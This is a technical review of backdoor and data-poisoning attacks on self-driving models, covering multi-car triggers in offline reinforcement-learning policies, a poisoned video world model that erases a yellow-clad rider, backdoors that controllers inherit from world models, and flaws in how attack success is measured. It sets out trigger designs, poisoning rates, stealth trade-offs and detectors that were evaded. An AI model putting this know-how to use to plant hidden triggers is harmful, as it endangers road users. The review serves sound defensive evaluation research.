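The researchers combined three triggers with two target behaviours, a sudden left turn and sudden braking. In the third trigger, one car brakes ahead of the victim on the left while another overtakes. They used a poisoning rate of 10% and trained with COptiDICE, which does well on MetaDrive. The table shows the share of trips that failed when the trigger appeared.

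| Trigger | Left turn, easy map | Left turn, harder maps | Braking, easy map | Braking, harder maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars pass on both sides | 100% | 100% and 100% | 100% | 100% and 100% |
| One passes, another overtakes | 100% | 100% and 89% | 85% | 76% and 70% |
| One brakes, another overtakes | 90% | 73% and 56% | 81% | 77% and 53% |

Triggers that required more precise timing between the cars worked less well. Clean agents failed 18% to 23% of the time on the harder maps, so the figures for those maps include trips that would have failed anyway.

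On the easy map, poisoned agents completed every trip when there was no trigger, and their rewards were 1% to 7% below the clean agent's. Results on the harder maps were mixed. When agents were poisoned using the trigger with cars on both sides, the failure rate on trips without the trigger fell from 23% to 15% on one map and rose from 18% to 33% on the other. Chance can easily shift a rate by several points over 100 trips, but the 15-point rise is probably real.

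The next table compares five learning methods, using the left turn and cars passing on both sides. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, and its safe version uses only recordings with few safety violations. BCQ learns from rewards but stays close to actions found in the data. CDT is designed for safety and uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to process a sequence of past states and actions.

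| Method | Easy map: clean, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Hard map: clean, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21% | 33% | 90% | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| Safe behaviour cloning | 23% | 35% | 92% | 27% | 36% | 71% |
| BCQ | 0% | 0% | 69% | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| COptiDICE | 0% | 0% | 100% | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| CDT | 10% | 15% | 73% | 22% | 34% | 65% |

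The paper describes the attack as successful against behaviour cloning, BCQ and COptiDICE. But on the hard map, behaviour cloning failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on arrivals. On the same map, poisoning raised BCQ's failure rate without the trigger from zero to 37%, which makes the attack easier to notice.

The safe version of behaviour cloning offered no protection, because the poisoned trips are short enough to accumulate few recorded safety violations and pass its filter. CDT did better than COptiDICE, which the researchers attribute to the randomness in how CDT chooses actions. CDT's sequence-based design may also help. *TrojanTO*, a paper on backdoors in such methods, reports that attacks that rely on false rewards are largely ineffective against them.

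A higher poisoning rate made the trigger more reliable but worsened ordinary driving. On the hard map, a clean COptiDICE agent earned an average reward of 267, while poisoned agents earned 268 at a rate of 10%, 256 at 20%, 180 at 30% and 67 at 40%. The attacker also contributes more data than the stated rate suggests, because negative training requires as many near-miss recordings as poisoned ones. At a rate of 10%, the attacker supplies roughly a fifth of the dataset.

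The tables don't report how often a clean agent fails when two cars pass it. The paper only illustrates one scene in which a clean agent drives on normally. *BADControl*, by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, does make this comparison for a simpler target, a cruise controller with a few settings tuned on driving data. The attacker's car repeatedly speeds up and slows down in front of an ordinary car, which copies the movement. Behind the ordinary car is a car with a poisoned controller, which amplifies the movement until the two collide. In one example, each cycle took about 11 seconds. When the attacker's peak acceleration was between 3.5 and 5 metres per second squared, every simulated attack on a poisoned controller caused a crash, while the same manoeuvres never caused one when the controllers were clean.

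### Why use two cars if one is enough

A single car also works as a trigger. On the easy map, with braking as the target behaviour, one car passing or overtaking made every trip fail. The equivalent two-car triggers caused failure rates of 100% and 85%. (The paper's single-car results for passing on the harder maps are identical to its two-car results in the main table, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

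Innocent drivers are less likely to activate a backdoor that requires two cars. If the trigger is one passing car, the victim will brake suddenly on almost any busy road, and its owner will soon discover the problem. To estimate how often the two-car triggers occur by accident, the researchers searched a sample of 50,000 records from NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements on American roads in 2005 and 2006. The number of times cars appeared together on both sides, about 15 metres ahead of another car, was 0.13% of the number of all passing events. The other two triggers were rarer.

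Accidental activations would be rare for one car but frequent across a fleet. If 1,000 poisoned cars were each passed 50 times a day, and 0.13% of those passes triggered the backdoor, there would be 65 accidental activations a day, each causing a sudden left turn or an emergency stop. The true number could be lower if the backdoor needs a closer match than the search required, or higher if it responds to any cars in the right places. Either way, an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden in a widely used system would need a much rarer trigger.

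The paper also reports that adding more attacking cars, up to four, barely affects ordinary driving, but the evidence for this is doubtful. For two cars, the graph shows a COptiDICE agent earning a reward of 388.06 in ordinary driving. In the main table, that is the clean agent's score, while the poisoned agent's score is 368.25.

### Smoothing stops the braking but not the turn

The researchers tested two defences that work during training. The first, also used in the tests on poisoned forecasts, clips unusually large gradients and adds noise. It had almost no effect, and every triggered trip still failed. The second smooths the recorded actions by averaging each with its neighbours. The table shows failure rates when cars passed on both sides.

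| Target behaviour | No defence | Smoothing, easy map | Smoothing, harder maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Braking | 100% | 21% | 24% and 31% |

The paper concludes that existing defences are insufficient, but smoothing did well against braking. If a single full-brake action of −1 lies between two throttle actions of 0.3, averaging the three gives about −0.13, which is very light braking. With smoothing, the car failed on the harder maps about as often as poisoned agents do without a trigger, although it still earned less reward. The researchers suggest that smoothing works poorly against the turn because turning involves both speed and steering. A simpler explanation is that a weakened turn can still take the car off the road, whereas a weakened brake only slows it for a moment.

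The results don't include ordinary driving after smoothing, so it is unclear how much the defence worsens it. Smoothing might also remove genuine emergency stops from the training data. The researchers left out defences designed for reinforcement learning because those look for fixed patterns in the input. One of the omitted defences was BIRD, which four of the researchers had helped develop. It missed most of the backdoors in the StarCraft teams.

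### Could a labelling company do this?

The study assumes that the attacker works for an outside company that labels driving data. Such companies have access to important datasets. The study notes that nuScenes and PandaSet credit Scale AI for their labels, and that BDD100K used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

But these workers mostly mark what the sensors recorded, for example by drawing boxes around vehicles. That could be enough to poison a forecasting model, because the marked positions become the paths that the model learns to predict. A driving policy, however, learns from steering, throttle and brake commands, which normally come from the car's own logs, and from rewards, which the developer usually calculates with a formula. A labelling company would have little reason to handle the commands or the rewards. The attacker also has to add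 recordings of specially arranged traffic, which is not part of labelling.

The paper says that the attacker doesn't know the details of the victim's learning problem, including the reward formula and the format of the states. This is hard to reconcile with the method, in which the attacker sets false rewards as a share of the maximum reward and records the trigger in the victim's state format.

Burbano and colleagues suggest more plausible routes, such as compromising the devices that log data in test vehicles, or corrupting an outside data supplier or a shared repository. A developer who downloads a complete dataset, including actions and rewards, would be exposed to this attack in the form the researchers tested.

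Such a developer could still recalculate the rewards. MetaDrive calculates them from the car's progress, collisions and departures from the road, so a high reward for swerving off the road wouldn't match the rest of the record. Correcting it would also remove the incentive that methods such as COptiDICE learn from. Recalculation wouldn't protect behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and copies the false action.

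## Video forecasts that erase a road user

A developer who checks every recorded action and reward can still end up with a backdoored car, because the backdoor may come from another model that the car relies on. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a model that forecasts driving video so that it usually left out an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow. A separate planning module that they trained on clean data then usually failed to give way to the rider. However, all the tests used edited recordings, and the rule for calling a plan unsafe is hard to reconcile with how the planning module normally behaves.

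### Forecasting in pictures

Trajectory predictors work with positions and maps, whereas a video world model forecasts camera images. Developers can use such a model to generate training data, to simulate traffic, as *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) does, or to help a car choose its actions.

*BadDreamer* targets VaViM, an openly available model trained mainly on dashcam videos from YouTube (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025, *VaViM and VaVAM*). VaViM receives up to eight frames, two per second. It divides each frame into 576 patches, replaces each patch with one of 16,384 codes called tokens, and predicts the next tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. VaVAM, a driving system, adds an action module to VaViM and plans the car's path as six waypoints over the next three seconds.

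Earlier attacks on video models had other aims. *BadVideo* planted a backdoor in models that generate video from text. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) presents an evasion attack, which manipulates the inputs of driving models after training.

### Clips in which a rider vanishes

Shuai and colleagues took eight-frame clips from nuScenes and edited a yellow-clad rider into the first four frames, adjusting his size, position and lighting so that he appears to approach through real traffic. They left the last four frames unchanged. Those frames already show the road without the rider, so the attacker doesn't have to fabricate a future in which he disappears.

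Fine-tuning on these clips minimises

$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{future frames}}\log P_\theta(q_i\mid q_{<i})$$

where qᵢ is a token and q₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the tokens before it. Suppose the model expects the rider to appear in a certain patch and gives the token for empty road a probability of only 10%. In a poisoned clip, empty road is the correct answer, so the patch adds −ln 0.1 = 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 90% reduces this to 0.1. In clean clips with other riders, the same change would increase the loss, so training favours a model that erases only the yellow one. The remaining patches show ordinary traffic and teach the model to forecast normally.

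The attack requires little editing. At a 5% poisoning rate, it used 1,500 altered images, or 375 sequences if each covers four frames, as in the published example. Because the training windows overlap, these images appeared in 2,613 training clips, and many of those clips must therefore show the rider in only some of the observed frames.

The stated poisoning rates of 2.5% and 5% are probably a little too low. The 853 and 1,707 clips poisoned per pass through the data are 2.5% and 5% of the training and validation clips combined, but 3.0% and 6.1% of the 28,130 training clips alone.

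### From the camera to the waypoints

The error passes through the system as follows:

1. The camera supplies four frames in which the yellow rider approaches.
2. VaViM turns the frames into tokens and computes features, which are lists of numbers that describe the scene.
3. VaViM uses the features to forecast the next four frames. The poisoned version forecasts a clear road.
4. The action module combines the features with a route command, such as "go straight". It starts from a random path and refines it in ten steps.
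5. The resulting waypoints continue towards the rider.

The action module takes VaViM's features of the observed frames as input, not the forecast frames, and Bartoccioni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet used VaViM's forecasts for planning. The poisoned features therefore probably cause both the false forecast and the action module's error, although Shuai and colleagues describe the module as acting on the false forecast.

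The published results fit this explanation. A forecast counts as corrupted if the rider is missing from all four future frames.

| World model | Observed frames with the rider | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe plan | Both in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Clean | Some or all | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 2.5% poisoned | All four | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
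| 2.5% poisoned | Some or all | 77.6% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| 5% poisoned | All four | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Some or all | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The next table shows how often the plan was unsafe when the forecast kept the rider, calculated from these rates for scenes with the rider in all four observed frames.

| World model | Unsafe plans when the forecast lost the rider | Unsafe plans when the forecast kept the rider |
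|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66% | 6% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 81% | 100% |
| 5% poisoned | 93% | 55% |

With 2.5% poisoning, the plan was unsafe in every scene where the forecast still showed the rider. A false forecast can't explain those plans, so the poisoning clearly harmed planning even when the forecast showed no sign of it. The last column covers few scenes, though, because the poisoned models rarely kept the rider in the forecast.

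Shuai and colleagues don't describe the set of triggered test scenes or explain how they judged whether a rider was visible. Their appendix lists 28 validation clips with the trigger for the 5% model, but no number of successes out of 28 gives 92.5%, so they must have used other scenes. Readers can't check whether those scenes overlapped with the training clips.

### Ordinary forecasts and false activations

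Shuai and colleagues measured the quality of forecasts without the trigger using FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The clean model scored 29.5, and the poisoned models scored 23.1 and 22.8. Poisoning shouldn't improve ordinary forecasts, so the clean model may have been a weak baseline. The researchers saved versions after two and 20 passes through the data but don't say which they compared. They give no FID for forecasts with the trigger.

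The error in ordinary waypoints is even harder to interpret. The average displacement error for the best of ten planned paths was 37.2 for the clean system and 33.8 for the one with 5% poisoning, with no unit given. If these are metres, neither system could drive, because even a plan to stand still would do better. Cars in nuScenes travel at most about 40 metres in three seconds, so that plan would be off by only about 23 metres on average for the fastest car. Bartoccioni and colleagues reported an error of about 1.00 for a model of the same size, using the best of five paths. The figures suggest that poisoning didn't make planning worse, but they don't establish that planning worked at all.

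The backdoor also responded to things that resembled the trigger. With the 5% model, both failures occurred together for 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles. These rates are about 2 and 2.5 times the clean model's 12.5% for the yellow rider, though the paper doesn't report the clean model's rates for the blue rider or the bicycle. Shuai and colleagues take the results as evidence that the backdoor is specific to the yellow rider, but a developer who tested the system on ordinary cyclists might notice these failures.

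This trigger is also unusual because it endangers the person who activates the backdoor. An attacker is unlikely to ride towards the car, so the victims would probably be delivery riders who happen to wear yellow.

### How far the plan would have to move

Shuai and colleagues don't report how many metres the trigger moved the waypoints. In one illustrated scene, the clean system steers left around the rider, while the poisoned one drives straight on. We can judge what size of change matters by using a rule from tests by Bartoccioni and colleagues, where a baseline system brakes for any object within two metres to either side and less than two seconds ahead. Under this rule, the car must either shift its planned path about two metres sideways to pass a rider directly ahead or slow down, which shortens the path by many metres.

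*BadDreamer* uses a much cruder rule for unsafe plans. In scenes where the car should yield, a plan is unsafe if its last waypoint is at least 1.0 (presumably metres) ahead of the car. The table applies this rule to a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

| Planned response | Position after three seconds | Unsafe under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 30 m ahead | Yes |
| Steer around the rider | About 30 m ahead, 2 m to the left | Yes |
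| Slow gently, at 2 m/s² | 21 m ahead | Yes |
| Brake hard, at 5 m/s² | 10 m ahead, stopped | Yes |

Even an emergency stop fails the test, as does the evasive manoeuvre that the paper shows as the correct response. Yet only 17.5% of the clean system's plans were rated unsafe. To achieve that, it would have had to plan to move less than a metre in most scenes, but Bartoccioni and colleagues found that VaVAM seldom stops or brakes urgently, even for a stationary bus. Perhaps the car was barely moving in most of the test scenes, or the researchers scored the plans differently from what they describe. The large gap between the clean and poisoned systems suggests that the trigger changed the plans, but not that it made safe plans dangerous.

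### No simulated drives and no real car

All the *BadDreamer* results come from recorded video, which doesn't change when the system plans a different path. The experiment therefore can't produce a collision, and the researchers state that they didn't measure any. They call the rider a physical trigger, but they added him by editing images and didn't test a real rider in front of a camera or put the system in a vehicle.

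They also didn't use a closed-loop simulator, in which the car's movements determine what its camera records next. Such a test is possible, since Bartoccioni and colleagues ran VaVAM in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that inserts vehicles on a collision course into scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Unpoisoned versions of VaVAM collided in 44% to 70% of the frontal tests, so a researcher would have to run the clean and poisoned systems on the same scenes to measure the backdoor's effect.

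### Inheriting a backdoor

After poisoning VaViM, Shuai and colleagues froze it and trained the action module on clean recordings of human driving. The module learned from VaViM's features when to avoid a road user and when to drive on, but never encountered the trigger. If the poisoned VaViM produces clear-road features when a yellow rider approaches, even a correctly trained module will drive on. A developer who downloads the poisoned model therefore gets the backdoor, and inspecting the action module's training data won't reveal it.

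The researchers call the attack transferable because the error passes from the world model to the action module. They tested only one action module, so it is unknown whether the same poisoned model would cause errors in others.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a controller can inherit a backdoor from a world model, though with simulated robots instead of cars. The attacker releases a poisoned world model, and the victim trains a new controller on futures that the model predicts. A coloured patch in the camera image moves the model's internal state to a point chosen by the attacker. From that point, the model predicts that one harmful action keeps the robot in a good state and that every other action leads to a bad state it cannot leave. The attacker chooses a point that also comes up in ordinary training, so the controller learns to take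 the harmful action there without ever encountering the patch.

A walking robot trained this way scored 961 without the patch and 42 with it. With a clean world model, the robot scored 940 in both cases, so the patch alone didn't cause the drop. The backdoor partly survived a change of task. When the victim trained the robot to run instead of walk, the patch reduced its score from 445 to 40, although only four of its six joints moved as the attacker intended. The attacker needs to know what type of controller the victim will use, because a controller that searches through possible actions requires a different attack.

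In that study, the harmful behaviour stopped when the patch disappeared. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, trained their backdoor to persist. They altered only the world model, not the existing controller. In several tasks, the simulated robot continued the attacker's action after the trigger, a magenta sphere, had gone. A similar backdoor in a car could affect its driving after the car had passed the trigger.

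A poisoned world model can also spread its errors through the data it generates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that one compromised world model could produce many poisoned examples for training other models. The developers of those models might never handle the compromised model or the original poisoned clips.

### Repair and detection

Shuai and colleagues didn't test any defences. In the robot experiments, moderate fine-tuning on clean data left the walking robot's backdoor fully active. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed it but lowered the robot's ordinary score to 670. Huang and colleagues tried pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs, followed by retraining. Removing 15% reduced the performance loss caused by the trigger from 50% to 28%, but the robot still followed the attacker's action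 while the sphere was visible.

Riaño and colleagues also tested a detector that blends each camera image with several clean ones. If the model's internal state barely changes between blends, the image probably contains a trigger. The detector separated triggered images from clean ones perfectly at first, but it did no better than chance after the researchers trained a backdoor that turned off when the image was blended.

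Comparing each forecast with what the camera records next might detect *BadDreamer*, since the camera would still show the rider half a second after the model had predicted a clear road. A car at 10 metres per second travels five metres in that time. However, this check would miss scenes in which the forecast kept the rider but the plan was still unsafe, which made up about 14% of triggered scenes with the 2.5% model.

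The poisoned data may be easier to catch before training. Shuai and colleagues edited only the images from the front camera, but nuScenes also contains lidar scans, in which the inserted rider would be missing. A developer could look for road users that appear in the images but not in the scans. This check isn't possible with the YouTube videos that made up most of VaViM's original training data, because they come from a single camera.

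## How attack success is measured against ordinary performance

The poisoned video model lost the yellow rider in 92.5% of triggered scenes, one backdoored StarCraft team had an attack success rate of 96.7%, and a poisoned driving policy failed 100% of its trips. These figures aren't directly comparable because each is a percentage of something different. Most of the studies also leave out a test that would separate the backdoor's effect from the trigger's own.

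The table compares ten attacks. An offline test scores a model on fixed recordings or images, whereas in a simulated test the model's output can change what happens next.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Share poisoned or compromised | Measure of ordinary performance | Measure of attack success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | One participant's model updates | 1 of 100 participants | Accuracy | Trigger images given the attacker's label | Offline |
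| Garg and colleagues | Four vehicles' updates and data | 4 of 40 vehicles | Error on unaltered images | Error from the true path | Offline |
| Gao and colleagues | Several agents' policies | Not stated | Game score | Game score with the trigger | Simulated |
| Fang and colleagues | One agent's observations and rewards | 2–5% of training games | Relative change in win rate or reward | Relative fall in win rate or reward | Simulated |
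| Xiao and colleagues | The model behind some agents | 4 of 8 agents | Team accuracy below the threshold | Poisoned agents giving the attacker's answer | Simulated discussion |
| He and colleagues | Messages from one to four cars | No poisoning | Detection precision | Detection precision under attack | Offline |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Training scenes, maps included | 5% in the main tests | Scenes less than 0.5 m worse than a clean model's (tCA) | Scenes more than 1 m worse (tASR) | Offline |
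| Messaoud and colleagues | Training scenes, futures included | Mostly 5–30% | Error from the true path | Error from the attacker's path | Offline |
| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Recorded states, actions and rewards | 10% in the main tests | Failed trips and reward | Failed trips and reward with the trigger | Simulated |
| Shuai and colleagues | Training video | 2.5–5% | Image quality and path error | Scenes that lose the rider or lead to an unsafe plan | Offline |

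None of these tests involved a real vehicle. Gu and colleagues at least stuck their Post-it note on a real stop sign.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The same result can produce very different figures for attack success, depending on the formula. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* reports that, on the hard map, a poisoned agent trained by behaviour cloning failed 31% of its trips when the trigger appeared, while a clean agent failed 25% without the trigger. Fang and colleagues' formula would divide the difference between the clean agent's 75% success rate and the poisoned agent's 69% by the clean agent's 75%, giving an attack success rate of only 8%.

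The percentage fall in reward also depends on where the reward scale starts. On the 8m map, the VDN team's average reward fell from 19.55 to 10.05, or by 48.6%. If the game gave every team an extra 20 points, the same play would earn 39.55 and 30.05, and the fall would be 24%.

Relative changes in win rate are meaningful because win rates have a natural zero, but they can make damage to ordinary play look small. On 2s3z, the backdoored MAPPO team won 90.8% of its games without the trigger, while the clean team won 97.9%. Fang and colleagues report this as a change of 7.3%, relative to the clean team's win rate. The share of games not won was more than four times as high, at 9.2% for the backdoored team and 2.1% for the clean team.

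ADE measures different things in different studies. In trajectory prediction, it compares a forecast with a recorded path. The driving-policy study uses it for the distance between the tested car's route and a clean agent's route, and reports 107 metres on the easy map when two cars passed the victim. If a poisoned car crashes early while the clean one drives on, the gap between them grows until the trip ends, so a longer route would raise the ADE without making the crash any worse.

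Poisoning rates aren't comparable either. One participant in a hundred could replace a whole federated model, whereas a model trained on a dataset with 1% of its data altered also learns from the other 99%. In StarCraft, a poisoning rate of 5% means that 5% of games are poisoned, and only part of each poisoned game has false rewards.

### What a threshold hides

Suppose poisoning increases the error by 0.1 metres in each of nine ordinary scenes and by 6 metres in a tenth. Nine of the ten increases are within the half-metre limit, so tCA is 90%, but the mean error rises by (9 × 0.1 + 6) ÷ 10 = 0.69 metres. If the error rose by 0.6 metres in all ten scenes, tCA would be 0%, even though the mean would rise by less and no single forecast would get much worse.

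Something like the first case seems to have happened to MMTransformer. When Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attacked it with TNT as the surrogate, its mean error on ordinary scenes rose from 0.70 to 1.56 metres, yet its tCA was 80.37%. These figures set a minimum for how bad the remaining scenes were. Each scene within the limit added less than 0.5 metres, so together they explain less than 0.40 metres of the 0.86-metre rise. The other 19.63% must account for the rest, which means their average increase was at least

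$$\frac{0.86-0.8037\times 0.5}{0.1963}\approx 2.3\text{ m}$$

In about one ordinary scene in five, the poisoned model's forecast was on average at least 2.3 metres worse than the clean model's. The same calculation for the last position in the forecast gives at least 6.6 metres in 17% of scenes. A model with a tCA of 80% may therefore not work well enough to use.

The success measure has a similar weakness, because an extra error of 1.1 metres counts as much as one of 10 metres. Researchers could avoid both problems by also reporting the mean error and the average error in the worst 5% of scenes.

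### Would a developer notice?

Calculating tCA requires a clean model trained on the same scenes, which a developer targeted by a poisoning attack normally doesn't have. The developer has only one model and has to judge whether its error on held-out data looks normal.

Developers would probably notice the increased error in MMTransformer, because it is more than twice the usual figure, the model's code is public and the dataset has a public leaderboard. A developer with a private dataset or a new kind of model would have no published figure to compare against and might conclude that the scenes were difficult. Even on a public dataset, the rise in HiVT's error from 0.66 to 0.75 metres could be mistaken for the effect of different training settings.

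The held-out data may be poisoned too, so Messaoud and colleagues also measured the error on validation data with the same share of altered scenes as the training data. This is the error the victim would see. On such data, a backdoored model can look better than a clean one. Suppose 10% of the validation scenes contain the trigger and the false future. If a clean model is off by 3.5 metres on ordinary scenes and 8.4 on poisoned ones, its average error is 3.99 metres. A backdoored model that is off by 3.8 and 3.6 metres has an average error of 3.78.

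| Model | Calculation | Average validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 8.4 | 3.99 m |
| Backdoored | 0.9 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 3.6 | 3.78 m |

A developer who chose the model with the lower validation error would choose the backdoored one.

### Four tests to isolate a backdoor

To measure what a backdoor does, researchers have to test a clean model and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. Let C and P be the scores of the clean and poisoned models, with a subscript of 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The backdoor's own effect is then

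$$(P_1-P_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

The first bracket is the change the trigger causes in the poisoned model. The second is the change it causes in a clean model, for example because a sticker covers part of a sign. General damage from poisoning cancels out because it affects both P₁ and P₀. The formula works less well near the end of the scale, since a model that already fails 95% of the time can't get much worse.

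Riaño and colleagues' backdoored walking robot scored 961 without the coloured patch and 42 with it, a drop of 919. The robot without the backdoor scored 940 in both cases, so the backdoor explains the whole drop.

The next table shows which of the four results other studies report.

| Study | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Yes | Used in tASR, but not listed | Yes | Yes |
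| Messaoud and colleagues | Yes | Only the distance from the attacker's path | Yes | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shuai and colleagues | On other measures | Yes | On other measures | Yes |

Fang and colleagues describe their attack success rate as comparing two teams that both face the trigger, but they define the clean team's win rate using games without the trigger. The score could therefore include some effect of the enemy unit's movements.

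That effect is probably small. To perform the trigger, the enemy unit walks back and forth for a few steps instead of fighting, which should help the clean team if anything. In the individual games the researchers examined, the teammates also behaved normally until the attack period began. But the trigger can only start when an enemy unit is in the right position, and games in which this happens may be easier or harder than average. Running the same manoeuvre against a clean team would show how large the effect is.

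The missing test is more important for the driving policy, because two cars passing close by could disturb a policy that nobody has poisoned.

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes another way to separate a backdoor's effect from that of the opponent's behaviour. In a two-player game, the researchers made the opponent act at random and compared an agent whose backdoor was active with a clean agent. The backdoored agent still earned less reward, so the opponent's skill couldn't explain the difference. The gap was hard to see at the first step but clear after about 40, so a test that ended too soon could miss a working backdoor.

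Pourkeshavarz and colleagues avoid the problem in Fang's comparison by subtracting the clean model's error on the same triggered scene.

Shuai and colleagues also tested a clean model with the trigger. The model with 5% poisoning lost the yellow rider in 92.5% of scenes, 73.7 percentage points more often than the clean model. Some of this gap may come from a general tendency to lose riders, since the poisoned model also lost a rider in blue in 34.2% of scenes. If the clean model lost blue and yellow riders equally often, the effect specific to the yellow rider would be 92.5 − 34.2 = 58.3 points.

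### Following the attacker's path or just missing the true one

A large error doesn't prove that the target behaviour appeared. In the attack by Messaoud and colleagues, the braking car raised the average error by 1.1 metres when the target was a right turn. That increase might have produced a good tASR, even though the forecasts may barely have followed the turn. Measuring the forecasts' distance from both the true path and the target path reveals such cases.

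The failure rate in the driving-policy study has the same weakness, because a trip counts as failed whether the car turned left as the attacker wanted or crashed for another reason. Counting how often the car performed the target action within a few seconds of the trigger would be more informative. Win rates are adequate for the StarCraft attack because the attacker only wants the team to lose.

Predicting several paths complicates both measurements. When Autobot predicted one path, a clean model's forecast was about 8.4 metres from the attacker's braking path. When it predicted five, the closest was on average 3.3 metres from the braking path and 2.7 metres from the attacker's turn. With five predictions, one is likely to be fairly near the attacker's path by chance, so a small distance is weaker evidence of a backdoor.

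The main paper by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues doesn't state how many paths each model predicted, but the clean models' low errors suggest that only the best of several was scored. If so, a scene would count towards tASR only if every predicted path was bad, so tASR would tend to understate the attack's success. tCA would tend to overstate how well the poisoned model handles ordinary scenes, because a scene could count towards it with one good path even if poisoning had ruined all the others.

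A planner takes all the predicted paths into account, so a better measure would add up the confidences of those that follow the path the attacker wants predicted. If three of five paths follow it, with confidences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model gives that path a total probability of 70%.

### False activations and unlucky training runs

False activations also need a baseline. When the intended trigger was cars passing on both sides, the poisoned driving agents that had undergone negative training failed 9% and 11% of near-miss trips on the harder maps, but 15% and 33% of ordinary trips. Being passed by another car is unlikely to have made them drive better, so the two sets of trips probably differed in some other way. Testing a clean agent on the same near misses would show how many failures the backdoor caused.

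How often a car meets something that resembles the trigger matters as much as the false activation rate. If it meets 100 riders in blue for every one in yellow, a 24.6% false activation rate means about 25 false activations for each encounter with the real trigger.

Results can also vary by chance. The driving-policy study tested each agent on 100 trips. If an agent's true failure rate is 18%, it will usually fail on between 10 and 26 of them. This range covers only differences between trips, and training a new agent from a different random starting point could shift the result further. The study reports two average rewards with the trigger present for what appears to be the same experiment, 82 in one table and 51 in another, without explaining whether they come from separate training runs. On the conference's checklist, the researchers marked the question about error bars as not applicable.

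Two clean models won't make identical forecasts either. If a second clean HiVT were at least half a metre worse than the first in 4% of scenes, its tCA would be 96%, and the poisoned model's 95.3% would be nearly as good. If the second clean model scored 99.5%, the same 95.3% would be a sign of real damage. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues don't report the tCA of a second clean model.

In the video experiment, the poisoned models scored more than six points better on image quality, and this lead is unexplained. It suggests that something other than poison can change the score by that much. If so, the score couldn't be used to detect a smaller amount of harm.

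### From forecast errors to collisions

Forecast errors of the same size can be harmless or dangerous, depending on their direction and how long they last. Suppose a self-driving car is 15 metres behind another car, both travelling at 10 metres per second. The car in front brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops in two seconds, after travelling 10 metres. A backdoor makes the predictor forecast that the car in front will continue at constant speed, so its forecast position at two seconds is 10 metres too far ahead.

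The self-driving car has 25 metres in which to stop, and braking takes 10 of them. If the false forecast lasts half a second, the car travels 5 metres before braking and stops with 10 metres to spare. If it lasts two seconds, the car travels 20 metres before braking, so it needs 30 metres in total and crashes.

Now suppose the car in front drives on normally while the backdoor makes the predictor expect it to stop. The error at two seconds is again 10 metres, and ADE and FDE treat the two errors as equal. But this time the self-driving car brakes unnecessarily. It can't hit the car in front, though a driver following closely might hit it from behind.

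Offline tests can't distinguish collisions from unnecessary emergency stops. The simulated trips in the driving-policy study come closer, but the study's failure rate combines crashes with other failures to arrive. To test a predictor, researchers could connect the clean and poisoned versions to the same planner, run both through the same simulated scenes, and count collisions and unnecessary emergency stops separately. Repeating the test with a second planner would show whether the result depends on how conservatively the first one is tuned.

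### A minimum report for one attack

Suppose an attacker poisons 1,600 of a predictor's 32,000 training scenes (5%). The trigger is a car braking behind a neighbouring vehicle, and it is meant to make the predictor falsely forecast that this vehicle will cut in front of the self-driving car. Researchers train five clean and five poisoned models from different random starting points. They test all ten on the same 2,000 scenes, then run 10,000 simulated drives for each of the four combinations of clean or poisoned model with the trigger present or absent. The following results are invented to show what a reader would need.

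| Average over five models | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Backdoor's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from the true path | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 1.1 m | 3.4 m | 2.1 m |
| Error in the worst 5% of scenes | 4.0 m | 4.5 m | 5.6 m | 9.0 m | 2.9 m |
| Most likely path follows the attacker's | 1% | 2% | 2% | 70% | 67 points |
| Drives with an emergency stop | 3% | 4% | 4% | 40% | 35 points |
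| Drives with a collision | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.3 points |

The last column uses the four-test formula. For the first row, it is (3.4 − 1.1) − (1.2 − 1.0) = 2.1 metres.

The attack controls most forecasts, but only about half of the false forecasts lead to an emergency stop, and few lead to a collision. Poisoning raises the mean ordinary forecasting error by only 0.1 metres, but by 1.6 metres in the worst 5% of scenes, so a developer who checks only the mean might not notice the attack.

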